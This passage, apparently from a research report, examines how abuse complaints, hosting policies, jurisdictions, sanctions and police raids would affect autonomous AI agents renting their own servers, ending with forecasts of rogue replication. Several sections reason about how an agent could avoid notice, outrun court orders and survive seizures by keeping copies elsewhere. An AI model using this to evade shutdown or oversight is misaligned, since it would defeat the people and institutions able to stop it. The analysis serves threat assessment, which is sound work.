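Suppose a rented server tries thousands of passwords on a small company's computer. The company's security software records the server's IP address, and the owner looks it up with a search tool from RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out addresses in Europe. The tool, described in the registry's *How to Find Abuse Contact Information*, returns the email address that the network's operator uses for complaints. A 2013 policy requires such a contact, according to RIPE NCC's *abuse-c Information*. The registry tries to keep the contacts valid, but it can do nothing if an operator doesn't reply.

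That operator may be several companies away from the customer. A network owner can let a customer, such as a reseller, handle complaints for its part of the network, according to RIPE NCC's *FAQs for abuse-c*. Small customers usually don't appear in the public records. The North American registry requires a public entry only for customers with eight or more IP addresses, according to Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists. A complaint about a single server therefore often goes to the upstream provider, which passes it to a reseller, which passes it to the customer. The anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG (2015) warns that each extra reseller can delay the response.

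An average-sized host can easily receive thousands of complaints a day, according to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017). Software sends many of them. Others come from volunteers, copyright firms and companies that banks pay to find phishing sites. These senders choose their targets according to their own interests. Banks, for example, put more effort into pursuing websites that imitated them than websites that recruited people to launder the stolen money.

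A host can ignore an abuse complaint, forward it to the customer and wait, help fix the problem, suspend the server or end the customer's contract. M3AAWG recommends that hosts confirm the complaint, notify the customer and give them time to fix the problem. If the customer doesn't respond, the host should suspend the service, and if the abuse continues, end the contract. M3AAWG would also let the host consider the account's size and age, so a large, long-standing customer may get more patience than a new one.

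If the host itself seems to be the problem, complainants can go to its upstream provider, the company that connects it to the internet. In 2008, upstream providers disconnected McColo, a host that served spammers. Spam fell significantly, but the spammers soon moved elsewhere.

### One host's response to 1.3 million complaints

Outsiders can see whether a server disappears, but not what the host did with the complaint. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) is a rare study of a host's internal records, which Dutch investigators had copied during a raid in September 2020. The paper doesn't name the company, but police, security firms and journalists had all called it bulletproof. It had its own data centre in the Netherlands and was registered in the Seychelles, and fewer than five people dealt with its customers. It was still in business in 2025.

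The records run from August 2011 to September 2020 and contain 1,309,540 complaints from 9,594 senders. The researchers sorted the complaints by keyword, and 95 of the 100 they checked by hand were in the right category. They also found 9,227 messages in which the company told a customer about the problem. They matched these messages to complaints about the same address from the preceding two weeks, which linked them to 34,240 complaints, or 2.6 percent of the total.

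In the table, a botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one person's control, and port scanning means probing other people's computers for services that might be open to attack. The last column gives the urgency M3AAWG recommends.

| Subject of complaint | Complaints | Led to a notification | Median delay, hours | Recommended urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 | Critical |
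| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 | Low |
| Botnet control, flooding attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 | High |
| Malware, phishing, password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 | Medium |
| Port scanning, comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 | Very low |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 | Varies by country |

Copyright complaints make up three quarters of the total and lower the overall rate, which would be 9.7 percent without them. One operator of decoy computers sent 30,467 automated complaints about comment spam and never received an answer. Without those complaints, the rate for scanning and comment spam would be about 7 percent instead of 3.9 percent.

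The percentages are also shares of complaints, not of customers. The complaints concerned 3,114 customers, so the company sent an average of about three notifications per customer, though surely not evenly. A customer who attracted hundreds of complaints could therefore expect to hear about some of them, even at a company that ignored nearly all the complaints it received.

### Whose complaints counted

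The company took spam more seriously than malware, although industry guidance ranks malware as more serious. Bijmans and colleagues attribute this to Spamhaus, whose listings hurt the host directly. In December 2011, the company told a customer, "Thousands of people can't email because of you." It explained that it had ignored the first listings, and that Spamhaus had then listed blocks of several hundred neighbouring addresses and finally the company's entire network.

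Customers who have done nothing wrong can't get themselves off the list. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* refers them to their provider, which must request removal once the abuse has stopped, so they complain to the host or leave. Spamhaus (2024) describes these wider listings as a rare last resort for hosts that don't respond, refuse to act or lie about having fixed the problem. In *Spamhaus flags any IP announced by our ASN as a criminal network*, a discussion among network operators, someone whose whole network was on the list was advised to terminate the customer who caused it.

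After 2011 the Dutch company notified customers of 60 percent of Spamhaus's reports about spam, 83 percent of those about scanning and comment spam, and 84 percent of those about botnets. Customers had six hours to deal with a botnet report, and the company automatically suspended those who didn't react. But it sometimes found a temporary way for customers listed by Spamhaus to keep sending email, so the abuse didn't always end when the company acted on a complaint.

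Network partners could put similar pressure on the company. Level 3, a large network that exchanged traffic with it, forwarded complaints from people who had seen violations of its rules. The company sent customers 93 notifications about these complaints, possibly because it feared losing the connection. It also acted quickly when a customer flooded other computers with traffic, because these attacks slowed its own network. It could detect them without a complaint.

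Pressure from the Dutch government seems to explain much of the change in how the company handled reports of child abuse material. The notification rate rose to 66 percent in 2019 and 85 percent in 2020, as the justice ministry pressed bad hosts to act. The company set up a website for takedown requests, and 94 percent of the reports submitted there led to a notification. Before that, the response depended heavily on who sent the report, even for this material. The British and Dutch national hotlines had notification rates of 16 and 24 percent over the whole period, while individuals got almost no response. A Canadian hotline that kept reporting by email received more than 38,000 automatic replies telling it to use the website.

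Copyright owners had less power because the company told customers that American copyright law did not apply to it. One anti-piracy firm's 126,085 complaints led to four notifications. But when lawyers or BREIN, the Dutch anti-piracy organisation, wrote to the company, it gave customers 12 to 24 hours to fix the problem.

Individuals who complained could not threaten anything comparable. At least 57,562 complaints came from Fail2Ban, a program that can automatically write to a network's owner after several failed logins. These complaints rarely led to a notification. Each took time to read and concerned a paying customer, and the company lost nothing by ignoring it.

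The detail in a report matters as well as power. Netcraft and PhishLabs, which get phishing sites taken down for clients, check each case and describe it in detail, which makes it easy to forward. 72 percent of Netcraft's reports and 54 percent of PhishLabs' led to notifications. In an earlier experiment with malware sites, which Jhaveri and colleagues review, 62 percent of the sites were clean within 16 days if the researchers had sent a detailed report, compared with 45 percent if they had sent none, and a bare report made no difference.

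A second experiment appears to contradict the Dutch findings. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* tested reports about hacked websites from three senders: a free email account, a university and an anti-malware charity. All three worked better than sending no report, with no significant difference between them. The two experiments are compatible if hosts respond to a sender's ability to harm them rather than its reputation, since neither the university nor the charity could block a host's email. The owners of hacked websites also had their own reasons to clean them up, unlike customers who rented a server to attack people.

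### Notification and removal

A notification means only that the company told its customer about the problem. Bijmans and colleagues found four customers it had cut off in nine years, all for flooding attacks. It never cut off the customer most reported for malware and phishing, an offshore server reseller who drew more than 18,000 complaints. In 2014 it took another reseller's servers offline and accused him of selling bulletproof hosting. He asked to settle the matter, and business soon continued as usual.

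The share of complaints that led to removal could be higher or lower than 2.6 percent. Some customers deleted the material after a notification, and others presumably did nothing. From 2015 the company required customers who streamed copyrighted material to put a complaint form on their own websites, so some later removals may not appear in its records. Employees may also have deleted complaints from the mailboxes.

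Whether this company was bulletproof is debatable. Bijmans and colleagues thought it made a minimal effort, aimed at protecting its business, and saw no intent from the start to enable abuse. They also compared its network with those of three other bad hosts and three reputable ones, and found several supposed warning signs, such as short-lived address ranges, in both groups. Their caution about judging a host from outside is sensible. But the company's own messages show that it knew what some of its resellers were doing and kept them, which is at least close to what "bulletproof" usually means.

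The study covers one company, and the researchers are reluctant to generalise from it. Better-behaved hosts presumably act on more complaints, but less notorious hosts also ignore them. In another experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues review, researchers rented space at 22 hosting services, put vulnerable websites there, hacked the sites and reported them. Half of the hosts never replied. Those that did most often suspended the website. When the researchers sent false complaints, three of the 22 suspended the account or warned the customer. Depending on the host, a customer can therefore attack people for months or lose a server without having done anything wrong.

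The law has also changed since the Dutch records ended. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires every host to process notices of illegal content. Only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations approved by national authorities, so an ordinary server host can still decide whose notices to handle first. The act would do little against a server that merely runs an AI agent, since it presumably contains nothing illegal.

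### What privacy hosts promise

Privacy hosts also ignore some complaints, but openly and for a different reason. BitLaunch and Cloudzy suspend customers for abuse. BearHost, which presents itself as a privacy host with servers in the EU, asks customers only for a working email address. It says in *Offshore VPS Hosting With Privacy Built In* that it requires an order from a court with jurisdiction and discards other takedown demands. It also distances itself from hosts that pretend no law applies to them.

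Requiring a court order makes sense in disputes about content. If a politician complains that an article is libellous, a host can't easily tell who is right, but a court can hear both sides. If the host removed articles on request, anyone could silence a critic with an email. Spam and attacks are different because the evidence is technical and the damage continues while the court deliberates. BearHost doesn't explain in its advertising how it treats a customer who sends spam, but if a host waited for a court order in such cases, its whole network could soon be on a blocklist, because Spamhaus can list it without one.

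Even a privacy host that forbids spam may struggle to stay off blocklists. LowEndBox, a trade blog about cheap servers, quotes the operator of MXroute, an email hosting company, who argues that a host can't both advertise privacy and stay in good standing with Spamhaus. The operator's reasoning is that privacy attracts criminals, who can do harm before the first complaint arrives, and that blocking such a host upsets few people because major brands have little reason to use it. This is one competitor's opinion and probably too absolute, since some privacy hosts remove spammers quickly. Still, a privacy host may have to be stricter about network abuse than a large cloud provider, because blocking a large cloud would cut off thousands of ordinary businesses.

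Under these policies, an agent that published articles someone disliked could expect a privacy host to resist complaints, but one that sent phishing messages might lose its server as quickly as at a mainstream host.

### What a complaint reveals about an agent

Bijmans and colleagues did not study AI agents, so their findings apply to agents only by inference. An agent that sent spam could end up on a blocklist within days, and the host would have a strong reason to act. An agent that ran a site imitating a bank would attract companies that the bank pays to find such sites. An agent that spread by breaking into computers, as in Palisade Research's experiment, would probably set off automatic complaints, although the Dutch company ignored most such complaints.

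An agent that writes software or runs a model on its own server is harder to find than most of the abuse that researchers study, because it has no victim who would look up its address. Jhaveri and colleagues explain that researchers rely heavily on spam data because anyone with a mail server can collect it. Hijacked computers that take no orders from a central server are much harder to discover. A quiet agent would leave even less evidence, because it hijacks no computers and pays its rent. The host might notice constant processor use, but many ordinary programs cause that too.

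A complaint usually contains an IP address, a time and a record of the harm. The host can match the address to an account, as the researchers did in the Dutch records for 99.7 percent of the company addresses they found in complaints. At a host without identity checks, the account may lead only to an email address and some payments. A list of failed logins doesn't show whether they came from an AI agent, a person running a script, or a hacked website whose owner doesn't know about it. The host then asks the customer to fix the problem, but a prompt, polite reply doesn't show whether a person wrote it.

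A host could therefore remove an agent after a complaint without anyone learning that it was an agent. The host would record the complaint as ordinary spam and close the case. Anyone who tried to count autonomous agents from complaint records would miss the agents that drew no complaints and most of those that did.

A complaint that only alleged the presence of an AI would probably achieve little. M3AAWG recommends that hosts first confirm that a complaint is valid, and most hosts have no obvious rule against running an AI program. A host that adopted such a rule would need a way to tell a forbidden agent from the many chatbots and automated tools that its other customers run. Complaints from strangers could not provide one, because strangers see only the server's outward behavior.

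### Whether earning money exposes an agent

One reply is that no agent can go unnoticed for long, because it has to earn money. A small server costs little, but running the model all day can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars a month. To earn that much, the agent has to deal with people, some of whom may complain.

The reply is convincing for agents that make their money from crime. Spam and fraud need many targets to be profitable, and any target may complain. The problem grows as agents copy themselves, since more copies mean more addresses and more victims. If honest work doesn't cover the cost of the model, agents may turn to crime and lose servers as a result.

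But many of the resulting complaints would not reach the host. A client who receives bad work from an agent will complain to the website where they hired it. Someone who gets a fraudulent message through a large email service may report it to that service and never see the address of the agent's server. Complaints about phishing sites often go elsewhere too. Jhaveri and colleagues explain that if criminals seem to have set up a site themselves, complainants ask the company that registered its domain name to suspend the name, which takes down the website but may leave the server running.

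Agents that earn money honestly also draw few complaints. The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe may have annoyed some readers, but bad writing doesn't count as abuse. An agent could also start with money from a human supporter and earn nothing for months. The need for income therefore makes criminal agents and large fleets easier to detect, but a few agents with modest, lawful earnings could escape notice. Payment companies and online marketplaces would have a better chance of spotting them than hosts would.

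### What a suspension costs

When a host suspends a server, the program on it stops and the disk becomes inaccessible. An agent running there loses its unfinished work and any data it had stored only on that disk. It may also lose prepaid rent and any balance on the account. If the disk held the only copy of the key to its cryptocurrency wallet, the agent also loses the money in that wallet.

The damage from a shutdown depends heavily on whether another copy of the agent is running. An agent with only one server stops when that server does, so it can't rent a replacement or answer the host's emails. M3AAWG advises hosts to give terminated customers time to retrieve their data, but a stopped agent can't use that time unless a person steps in. M3AAWG also advises hosts to give the owners of fraudulent accounts no data and no warning, and a host might well treat an account with an invented name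 as fraudulent.

If another copy survives, the loss is smaller but depends on the type of agent. An API-dependent agent's files may total less than a megabyte, and a new server is ready in minutes. A self-hosting agent has to find another machine with enough memory, perhaps pay a setup fee, and reinstall the model. Downloading the trillion-parameter model described earlier, which is about 525 GB, would alone take at least 70 minutes at a gigabit per second. The new copy must then reprocess any long text it was working on, which takes minutes more on a server without a GPU.

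Suspensions also interrupt income. Clients may not wait for late work, and an online service may flag a login from a new address. Upstream providers ended almost one in five of MaxiDed's server leases early, so its customers treated servers as disposable. Switching servers this way is easier for someone who sends spam for a week than for an agent whose earnings depend on a steady reputation.

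## Jurisdictions, seizures and sanctions

If a host ignores complaints and its suppliers keep serving it, stopping it requires legal action. Governments have power mainly within their own borders, and a hosting business often has parts in several countries. An advert for offshore hosting typically names only one of those countries.

### Where the law can reach a host

Registration gives a government the least power over a hosting company. The country of registration can demand the company's records, fine it or strike it off the register, but these measures don't switch off a server abroad, and the owners can set up a new company cheaply.

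The owners are harder to replace. Police can arrest them where they live, and courts there can take their money. But Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, so Western police can usually arrest a Russian owner only if he travels abroad.

Police can seize a server in the country where it is located, wherever the hosting company is registered. This is the most damaging outcome for customers, because their programs stop and they lose their disks.

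A host also depends on other companies for IP addresses, a connection to the rest of the internet, a domain name and a way to receive money. RIPE NCC, the European address registry, is in Amsterdam. Verisign, which runs the .com and .net registries, is in Virginia. The sanctions on Cryptomus, a Canadian company, threatened the income of hosts in other countries.

### A Seychelles company with Dutch servers

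Suppose a host is registered in the Seychelles and has an owner in Serbia, 100 servers in a data centre near Amsterdam and a website ending in .com. The table shows what each country's authorities could do if they had legal grounds and any court approval they needed.

| Authority | Could seize | Could order | Could only request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The 100 servers | The data centre to hand over records or cut off data | Company records from the Seychelles, the owner's arrest in Serbia |
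| Seychelles | Company assets on the islands, often none | The company's local agent to name the owner | Action against the servers |
| Serbia | The owner's computers and money | The owner to appear in court | Action against the servers |
| Germany | Nothing in this example | Customer data from the host's EU representative, if it has one | Seizure of the servers |
| United States | The .com domain | American suppliers to hand over data or stop serving the host | Seizure of the servers, the owner's arrest |

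The Dutch authorities are in the strongest position to act against the host, although it would probably advertise itself as a Seychelles company. Bijmans and colleagues studied the complaint records of a Dutch host that did the same, and investigators raided it despite its Seychelles registration.

A formal request between governments passes through ministries and courts on both sides. The European Commission has put the average time at ten months, though requests between EU countries are quicker and harder to refuse. Many countries also refuse to search or seize anything for another country unless the conduct is also a crime under their own law. That could matter for AI agents, because simply running one on a rented server is not obviously a crime anywhere.

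The result would change if the host were a reseller and the 100 servers belonged to an American cloud company. American prosecutors could then order that company to hand over the data, even though the machines were in Amsterdam.

### What the advertised countries protect

Six countries illustrate the range of what hosts advertise.

| Country | What its law protects | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
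| Seychelles | Owners' names, which are not in a public register | Seizure of servers, which are usually in another country |
| Iceland | Journalists' sources | Icelandic police copied a server of the Silk Road drug market for American investigators in 2013 |
| Switzerland | Residents and companies from direct orders by foreign police | Swiss authorities can issue the order themselves after a foreign request |
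| Netherlands | Hosts from American copyright notices, which have no legal force there | Dutch police have repeatedly seized hosts' servers |
| Romania | Users from general data retention, which its Constitutional Court has twice struck down | EU rules on illegal content and electronic evidence apply |
| Russia | Citizens from extradition | Russian police can arrest hosts, and Russian law has required hosts to identify customers since December 2023 |

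Hosts often advertise that they ignore the DMCA, the American law behind most copyright notices. This means little, because any host outside the United States can do the same. Nearly every country has its own copyright law, so the owner of a film can still sue in a local court.

Iceland's reputation rests partly on a 2010 resolution in which its parliament called for some of the world's strongest protections for free expression, but parliament later enacted only part of the plan. Switzerland's protection is mostly procedural. In 2021 the Swiss email company Proton recorded a French climate activist's IP address and handed it over because a French request had led to a binding Swiss order.

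These laws can help a newspaper whose critics want to sue it abroad, and can slow a foreign investigation. No country in the table protects a server from that country's own police. For an AI agent, the practical benefit of an offshore location would be the delay while one government asks another for help.

### Sanctions on Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

Governments can impose sanctions without a trial. Sanctions freeze the target's assets and forbid dealings with it, as Britain's order against Cryptomus did. In 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Russian hosts whose owners they could not easily arrest.

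Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States and Britain sanctioned Zservers on 11 February for supplying LockBit, a ransomware group that locked victims' files until they paid and had extracted more than $120 million. Britain also sanctioned six members of the business and its British front company, XHOST, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*. The American listing included three Bitcoin addresses so that exchanges could recognise payments to Zservers.

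Zservers was based in the Siberian city of Barnaul but had machines in the United States, Russia, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). The sanctions made it harder for Zservers to pay and be paid, but it was the Dutch police who shut down machines, and they could not seize those in Russia.

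The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025. Aeza had rented servers to ransomware groups, password thieves and a Russian drug market, and had used a British branch to lease IP addresses to criminals, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Russia may refuse to extradite its citizens, but its own police had already arrested two of Aeza's leaders over the drug market.

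Under American rules, the freeze also covers any company that is at least half owned by listed people, counting their shares together. Three of Aeza's leaders each held 33 percent of it. If they had founded a replacement with the same shares, the freeze would have covered it automatically because together they would have owned more than half.

Aeza moved its addresses to Hypercore, a British company, according to Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*. It also appointed a new director and used front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to *Media Land Sanctioned*, a summary of the American allegations by the security company Gridinsoft. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, 141 days after the United States first sanctioned Aeza.

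Some suppliers kept their sanctioned customers. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, found that aurologic, a German company that connects other networks to the internet, continued to serve sanctioned networks. It describes this as complying with the law without trying to avoid risk. American sanctions apply mainly to Americans, so a European supplier may be free to keep a customer that an American supplier must drop. The European supplier still takes a risk, because the US Treasury can penalise foreigners who cause Americans to violate sanctions.

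The three governments again acted together to sanction Media Land, also Russian, on the same day as Hypercore. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025) names two companies and two of their staff. American prosecutors had also charged three alleged operators in a case involving about $62 million in victims' losses, according to Martin. One of the sanctioned subsidiaries is called Data Center Kirishi, after a town near St Petersburg. If Media Land owns a data centre there, Western police cannot raid it the way the Dutch raided Zservers' machines.

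In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), a British police official predicted that the sanctions on Media Land would make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from attacks. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much business Media Land has lost since then.

### Stark Industries and the Dutch raids

Stark Industries is the best-documented example of a host that moved before it was sanctioned. The dates come mainly from Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) and another KrebsOnSecurity report (2026).

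- 10 February 2022: Stark begins business, two weeks before Russia invades Ukraine.
- May 2024: KrebsOnSecurity describes Stark as a major source of attacks on European targets.
- 10 April 2025: Stark starts moving its Russian infrastructure to a company called UFO Hosting.
- 8 May 2025: Moldovan and EU media report, from leaked documents, that the EU plans to sanction the brothers who own Stark.
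- 20 May 2025: The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers.
- 24 June 2025: The business takes the name the.hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans.
- 18 May 2026: Dutch investigators arrest two men and search five sites, seizing more than 800 servers.

The leak gave the owners 12 days' notice. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states, so many officials see the names in advance. But the first known move came four weeks before the leak, so the owners had either heard something earlier or made that move for another reason.

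By 20 May they had already transferred Stark's network number to a new organisation in RIPE NCC's records, according to GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game*. The timing mattered because RIPE NCC freezes a sanctioned member's registrations, which stops the member from transferring its addresses but leaves them working. Recorded Future argues that sanctions on such hosts will fail unless RIPE NCC intervenes and governments act together. RIPE NCC has reason to be cautious, since withdrawing addresses would also cut off a host's innocent customers.

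Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that GreyNoise found a "seamless migration" of malicious activity from Stark's old network to WorkTitans between August and November 2025. According to data reviewed by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, pro-Russian attackers used WorkTitans and its network supplier, MIRhosting, more than any other networks to attack Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's November elections.

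The raids came 363 days after the sanctions. According to a message to the.hosting's customers, reproduced by KrebsOnSecurity, the data on the server was lost and could not be recovered. An AI agent whose only copy was on that server would have been lost that day, even if it could have moved quickly with a warning.

The Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, suspects the two men of supplying economic resources to a sanctioned business. It believes WorkTitans served as a front, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026). Supplying a sanctioned business may be easier to prove than complicity in cyberattacks, because prosecutors can focus on whom the companies served without having to show what they knew about each attack.

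MIRhosting's founder, one of the two suspects, says that WorkTitans received the hardware and customers before the sanctions. FIOD says the transfer happened around the same time as the sanctions, and the law firm Willkie (2026) summarises FIOD's account as saying it happened shortly after them. The timing could matter in court, but a sale before the sanctions would not settle the case if the brothers kept control afterwards. Dutch investigators released the founder and the other man after questioning, but both remain suspects, according to CNews' *Власти Нидерландов конфисковали 800 серверов у компании с предположительно российскими корнями* (2026).

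### First VPN and its false names

First VPN sold hidden internet connections and servers to ransomware groups. It had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, claiming that it kept no logs and refused to help the police. European and North American authorities dismantled it in May 2026, The Hacker News reported. The United States sanctioned the service and its administrator in July.

Complaints about First VPN's servers had given its administrator a bad reputation, and some companies might have refused his business. He bought servers under at least two false identities, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

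His use of false names supports both sides of the argument over identity checks. Hosts could have kept him out if they had known his real name, but he evidently got servers under false ones, and the service lasted about 12 years. It is unclear whether those hosts asked for documents or just a name on a form.

### Virtualine after the seizure

The US Justice Department announced the seizure of Virtualine's domain, virtualine.net, on 27 October 2026, and an FBI notice replaced the company's homepage. Seizing a domain takes down a host's website but does not stop its servers, which customers can still reach through their IP addresses. The Dutch police stopped some of Virtualine's servers by seizing them.

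Under its "protection plan", Virtualine would move a customer's server after a police request. This would not have helped against the Dutch seizure, because police who plan to take a machine have no reason to send a request first.

Within hours of the seizure, Virtualine published an open letter on another domain, virtualine.org, and told customers on Telegram that their data was safe. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reported that the letter's author claimed a rebrand might take a day or less. A website could plausibly be rebranded that quickly, but replacing dozens of physical servers would take longer. Police also seized the company's customer data and are now taking action against those customers, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster*.

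Parts of Virtualine's network were still reachable afterwards, but few other networks still carried its routes. Silent Push, the security company that measured this, considers it a sign of serious trouble. TRM Labs more cautiously described the business as disrupted but not shut down, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). Virtualine had received close to a fifth of the illicit money that TRM traced to bulletproof hosts in 2026, and hosts that received the rest remain even if Virtualine never returns.

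The security company Intel 471 found in August 2026 that earlier crackdowns had driven customers to newer hosts run by former resellers, according to Martin. The market had split into smaller businesses, but demand remained. Smaller hosts may be harder for police to find, but each has fewer machines and probably less money to survive a raid.

### The November 2025 guide for internet providers

On the day of the Media Land sanctions, nine agencies from six countries published CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which gives voluntary advice on making bulletproof hosts less useful. The advice is mainly for internet service providers and people who defend company networks.

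The agencies recommend that both groups keep a list of addresses they are highly confident are malicious, check their traffic against it, and block an address when the benefit outweighs the harm. They also recommend that the groups record the reason for each block, review the list regularly, remove addresses that pass to legitimate users, and give people a quick way to challenge blocks they think are mistaken.

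The agencies also suggest that internet providers agree on a common code of conduct, write it into their contracts with one another and block a bad network's malicious address ranges for a set period, such as 90 days. After that, the providers should ask the network or its upstream provider to confirm that the abusive customers have gone. If nothing has changed, they should renew the block.

The effect of such a block depends on whether it covers the host's network number or its addresses. A host can get a new network number in two to five business days and move its old addresses to it. If a provider blocked only the old number, the block could be useless for about 83 of its 90 days. A block on the addresses would still work after the change, so the host would also have to find new addresses.

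The agencies also want providers to know their customers, since many bulletproof hosts lease machines from legitimate companies. Besides the identity documents and one-cent payment described earlier, they suggest collecting company details and having new customers send the provider a verification code. The usual method, in which the customer receives a code, is weaker because criminals use disposable email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. An AI agent with a normal email account could still pass this test, but the document and bank checks would be harder to pass.

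The agencies repeatedly warn that blocking can harm legitimate networks. Bulletproof hosts often spread their customers over many networks and make up only a small part of each, so blocking an entire network can cut off legitimate businesses. The agencies therefore recommend weighing the risk for each entry on the list before deciding whether to block a whole network, a range of addresses or a single address. A narrower block affects fewer legitimate businesses but needs constant updating as hosts change addresses.

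The agencies hope criminals will have to move to companies that answer complaints and police requests. That would also help against AI agents, but only if someone had grounds to complain about them.

### How long enforcement takes

The table gives the time from the earliest known sign of trouble to official action. Techzine's *Politie haalt duizenden servers neer van 'bulletproof' hoster* describes an unnamed host in the table, which had servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer. Police seized the host's 250 physical servers on 12 November 2025, which took thousands of virtual servers offline.

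| Host | Early sign of trouble | Action | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First VPN | Adverts on criminal forums, 2014 | Takedown, May 2026 | About 12 years |
| Virtualine | Links to cybercrime, 2022 | Seizures, October 2026 | 4 to 5 years |
| Host in The Hague and Zoetermeer | Appears in criminal investigations, 2022 | Seizure, November 2025 | 3 to 4 years |
| Stark Industries | Press investigation, May 2024 | EU sanctions, May 2025 | 1 year |
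| WorkTitans | Press investigation, September 2025 | Raids, May 2026 | 8 months |
| Hypercore | Sanctions on Aeza, July 2025 | Sanctions, November 2025 | 141 days |

These times don't all measure official delay. Police may have connected Virtualine with crimes from 2022 only later, and they sometimes leave a host running while they collect evidence. Even after police and child-protection groups began complaining to Virtualine about the abuse forum in January 2026, the seizures took another nine months. The table leaves out hosts that nobody has acted against, so the typical delay is probably longer than it shows.

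Authorities acted faster when they already knew the people or network involved, as with WorkTitans and Hypercore. They could follow a business from one name to the next, but still needed months.

An API-dependent agent can start on a new server within minutes, and an agent that hosts its own very large model may need only an hour or two if a suitable machine is available. No process in the table could follow an agent from server to server, and a court order for one address would often arrive after the agent had left.

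Some legal tools are faster. Under the EU's electronic evidence rules, a host normally has ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency. Many countries can also ask one another to preserve data while a formal request is pending. These measures produce evidence but don't stop a program from running. A cooperative host or upstream provider can switch off a server in minutes without waiting for a court, so a government trying to catch an agent that moves between servers would depend on such companies.

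Speed gives less protection against a surprise seizure than against sanctions. Stark's owners escaped the sanctions because they had time to prepare, while WorkTitans' customers lost their data in the raids. An agent would survive such a raid only if it already had a working copy elsewhere.

All these actions also began with suspected crimes or sanctions violations, so the main risk to an agent that harmed nobody would be losing its server when police pursued the host or its other customers.

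### The cost to lawful hosts and their customers

Nesterenko, MIRhosting's founder, told KrebsOnSecurity that "closing or damaging a legitimate Dutch infrastructure company will not stop cybercrime" but would harm many innocent people. He is a suspect and has an obvious interest in the argument, but the Dutch police make a similar point. 112Groningen's *Politie waarschuwt hostingsector voor hosting resellers* describes a police letter warning hosting companies that if they rent to criminal resellers, police may seize their servers and their other customers will suffer.

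MIRhosting says it gave WorkTitans only space, power and a network connection, and had no access to customers' data, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). It also says it received no complaints about the attacks before the press reports. European law generally protects a host from liability for customers' material until the host knows the material is illegal, and gives companies that merely carry traffic even more protection. Without such rules, hosts would have to inspect everything their customers did. But the rules only cover liability for information a company carries or stores, and don't permit it to supply a business under sanctions.

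The United States can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations even on a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed person. A payment company or upstream provider that can't tell who owns a small offshore host may find it safer to refuse its business. Privacy hosts are more exposed to this than large clouds because they know less about their customers and bring in less money.

The Dutch police sent hosting companies a list of resellers that advertise bulletproof services along with their letter, and urged them to check whether any were customers. This measure may require the fewest resources, because a host can end a contract without a raid or a trial. The police compile the list from open sources, including the resellers' own adverts, so many entries should be easy to justify. But they do not publish it, so a lawful reseller listed by mistake could lose its suppliers without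 finding out why.

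## How much capacity this adds up to for autonomous agents

An AI agent can get a small server for an email address and a few euros a month. Whether that counts as meaningful capacity depends on what the agent has to achieve. Forecasts tend to run together three thresholds:

- Survival: one agent pays its own costs and is still running after a year.
- Persistence: a population of agents replaces copies at least as fast as hosts, police and AI companies remove them.
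- Scale: agents run enough strong models at once to do harm well beyond the spam and fraud that people already commit.

There is no agreed number of agents that counts as operating at scale. A workable test figure is 1,000, comparable to the staff of a sizeable company, all working at the same time and using an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters.

Qu and colleagues instead sort agents into four levels of independence. A level 1 agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts and money. A level 2 agent earns enough to cover its costs but runs on one host, which can end it by shutting down one machine. A level 3 agent survives by copying itself, and a level 4 agent also rewrites its own strategies and code when conditions change. Survival corresponds roughly to level 2 and persistence to level 3, but no level requires a large population, and a family of ten agents could reach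 level 4. Qu and colleagues argue that rare agents can still matter, citing early malware, botnets and blockchains, which looked marginal at first. Those examples only partly support the argument, because botnets and blockchains had most of their effect after they had grown.

### What forecasters disagree about

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of what it calls rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, keep them, and evade shutdown. METR saw no decisive barrier to agents acquiring computing power at scale.

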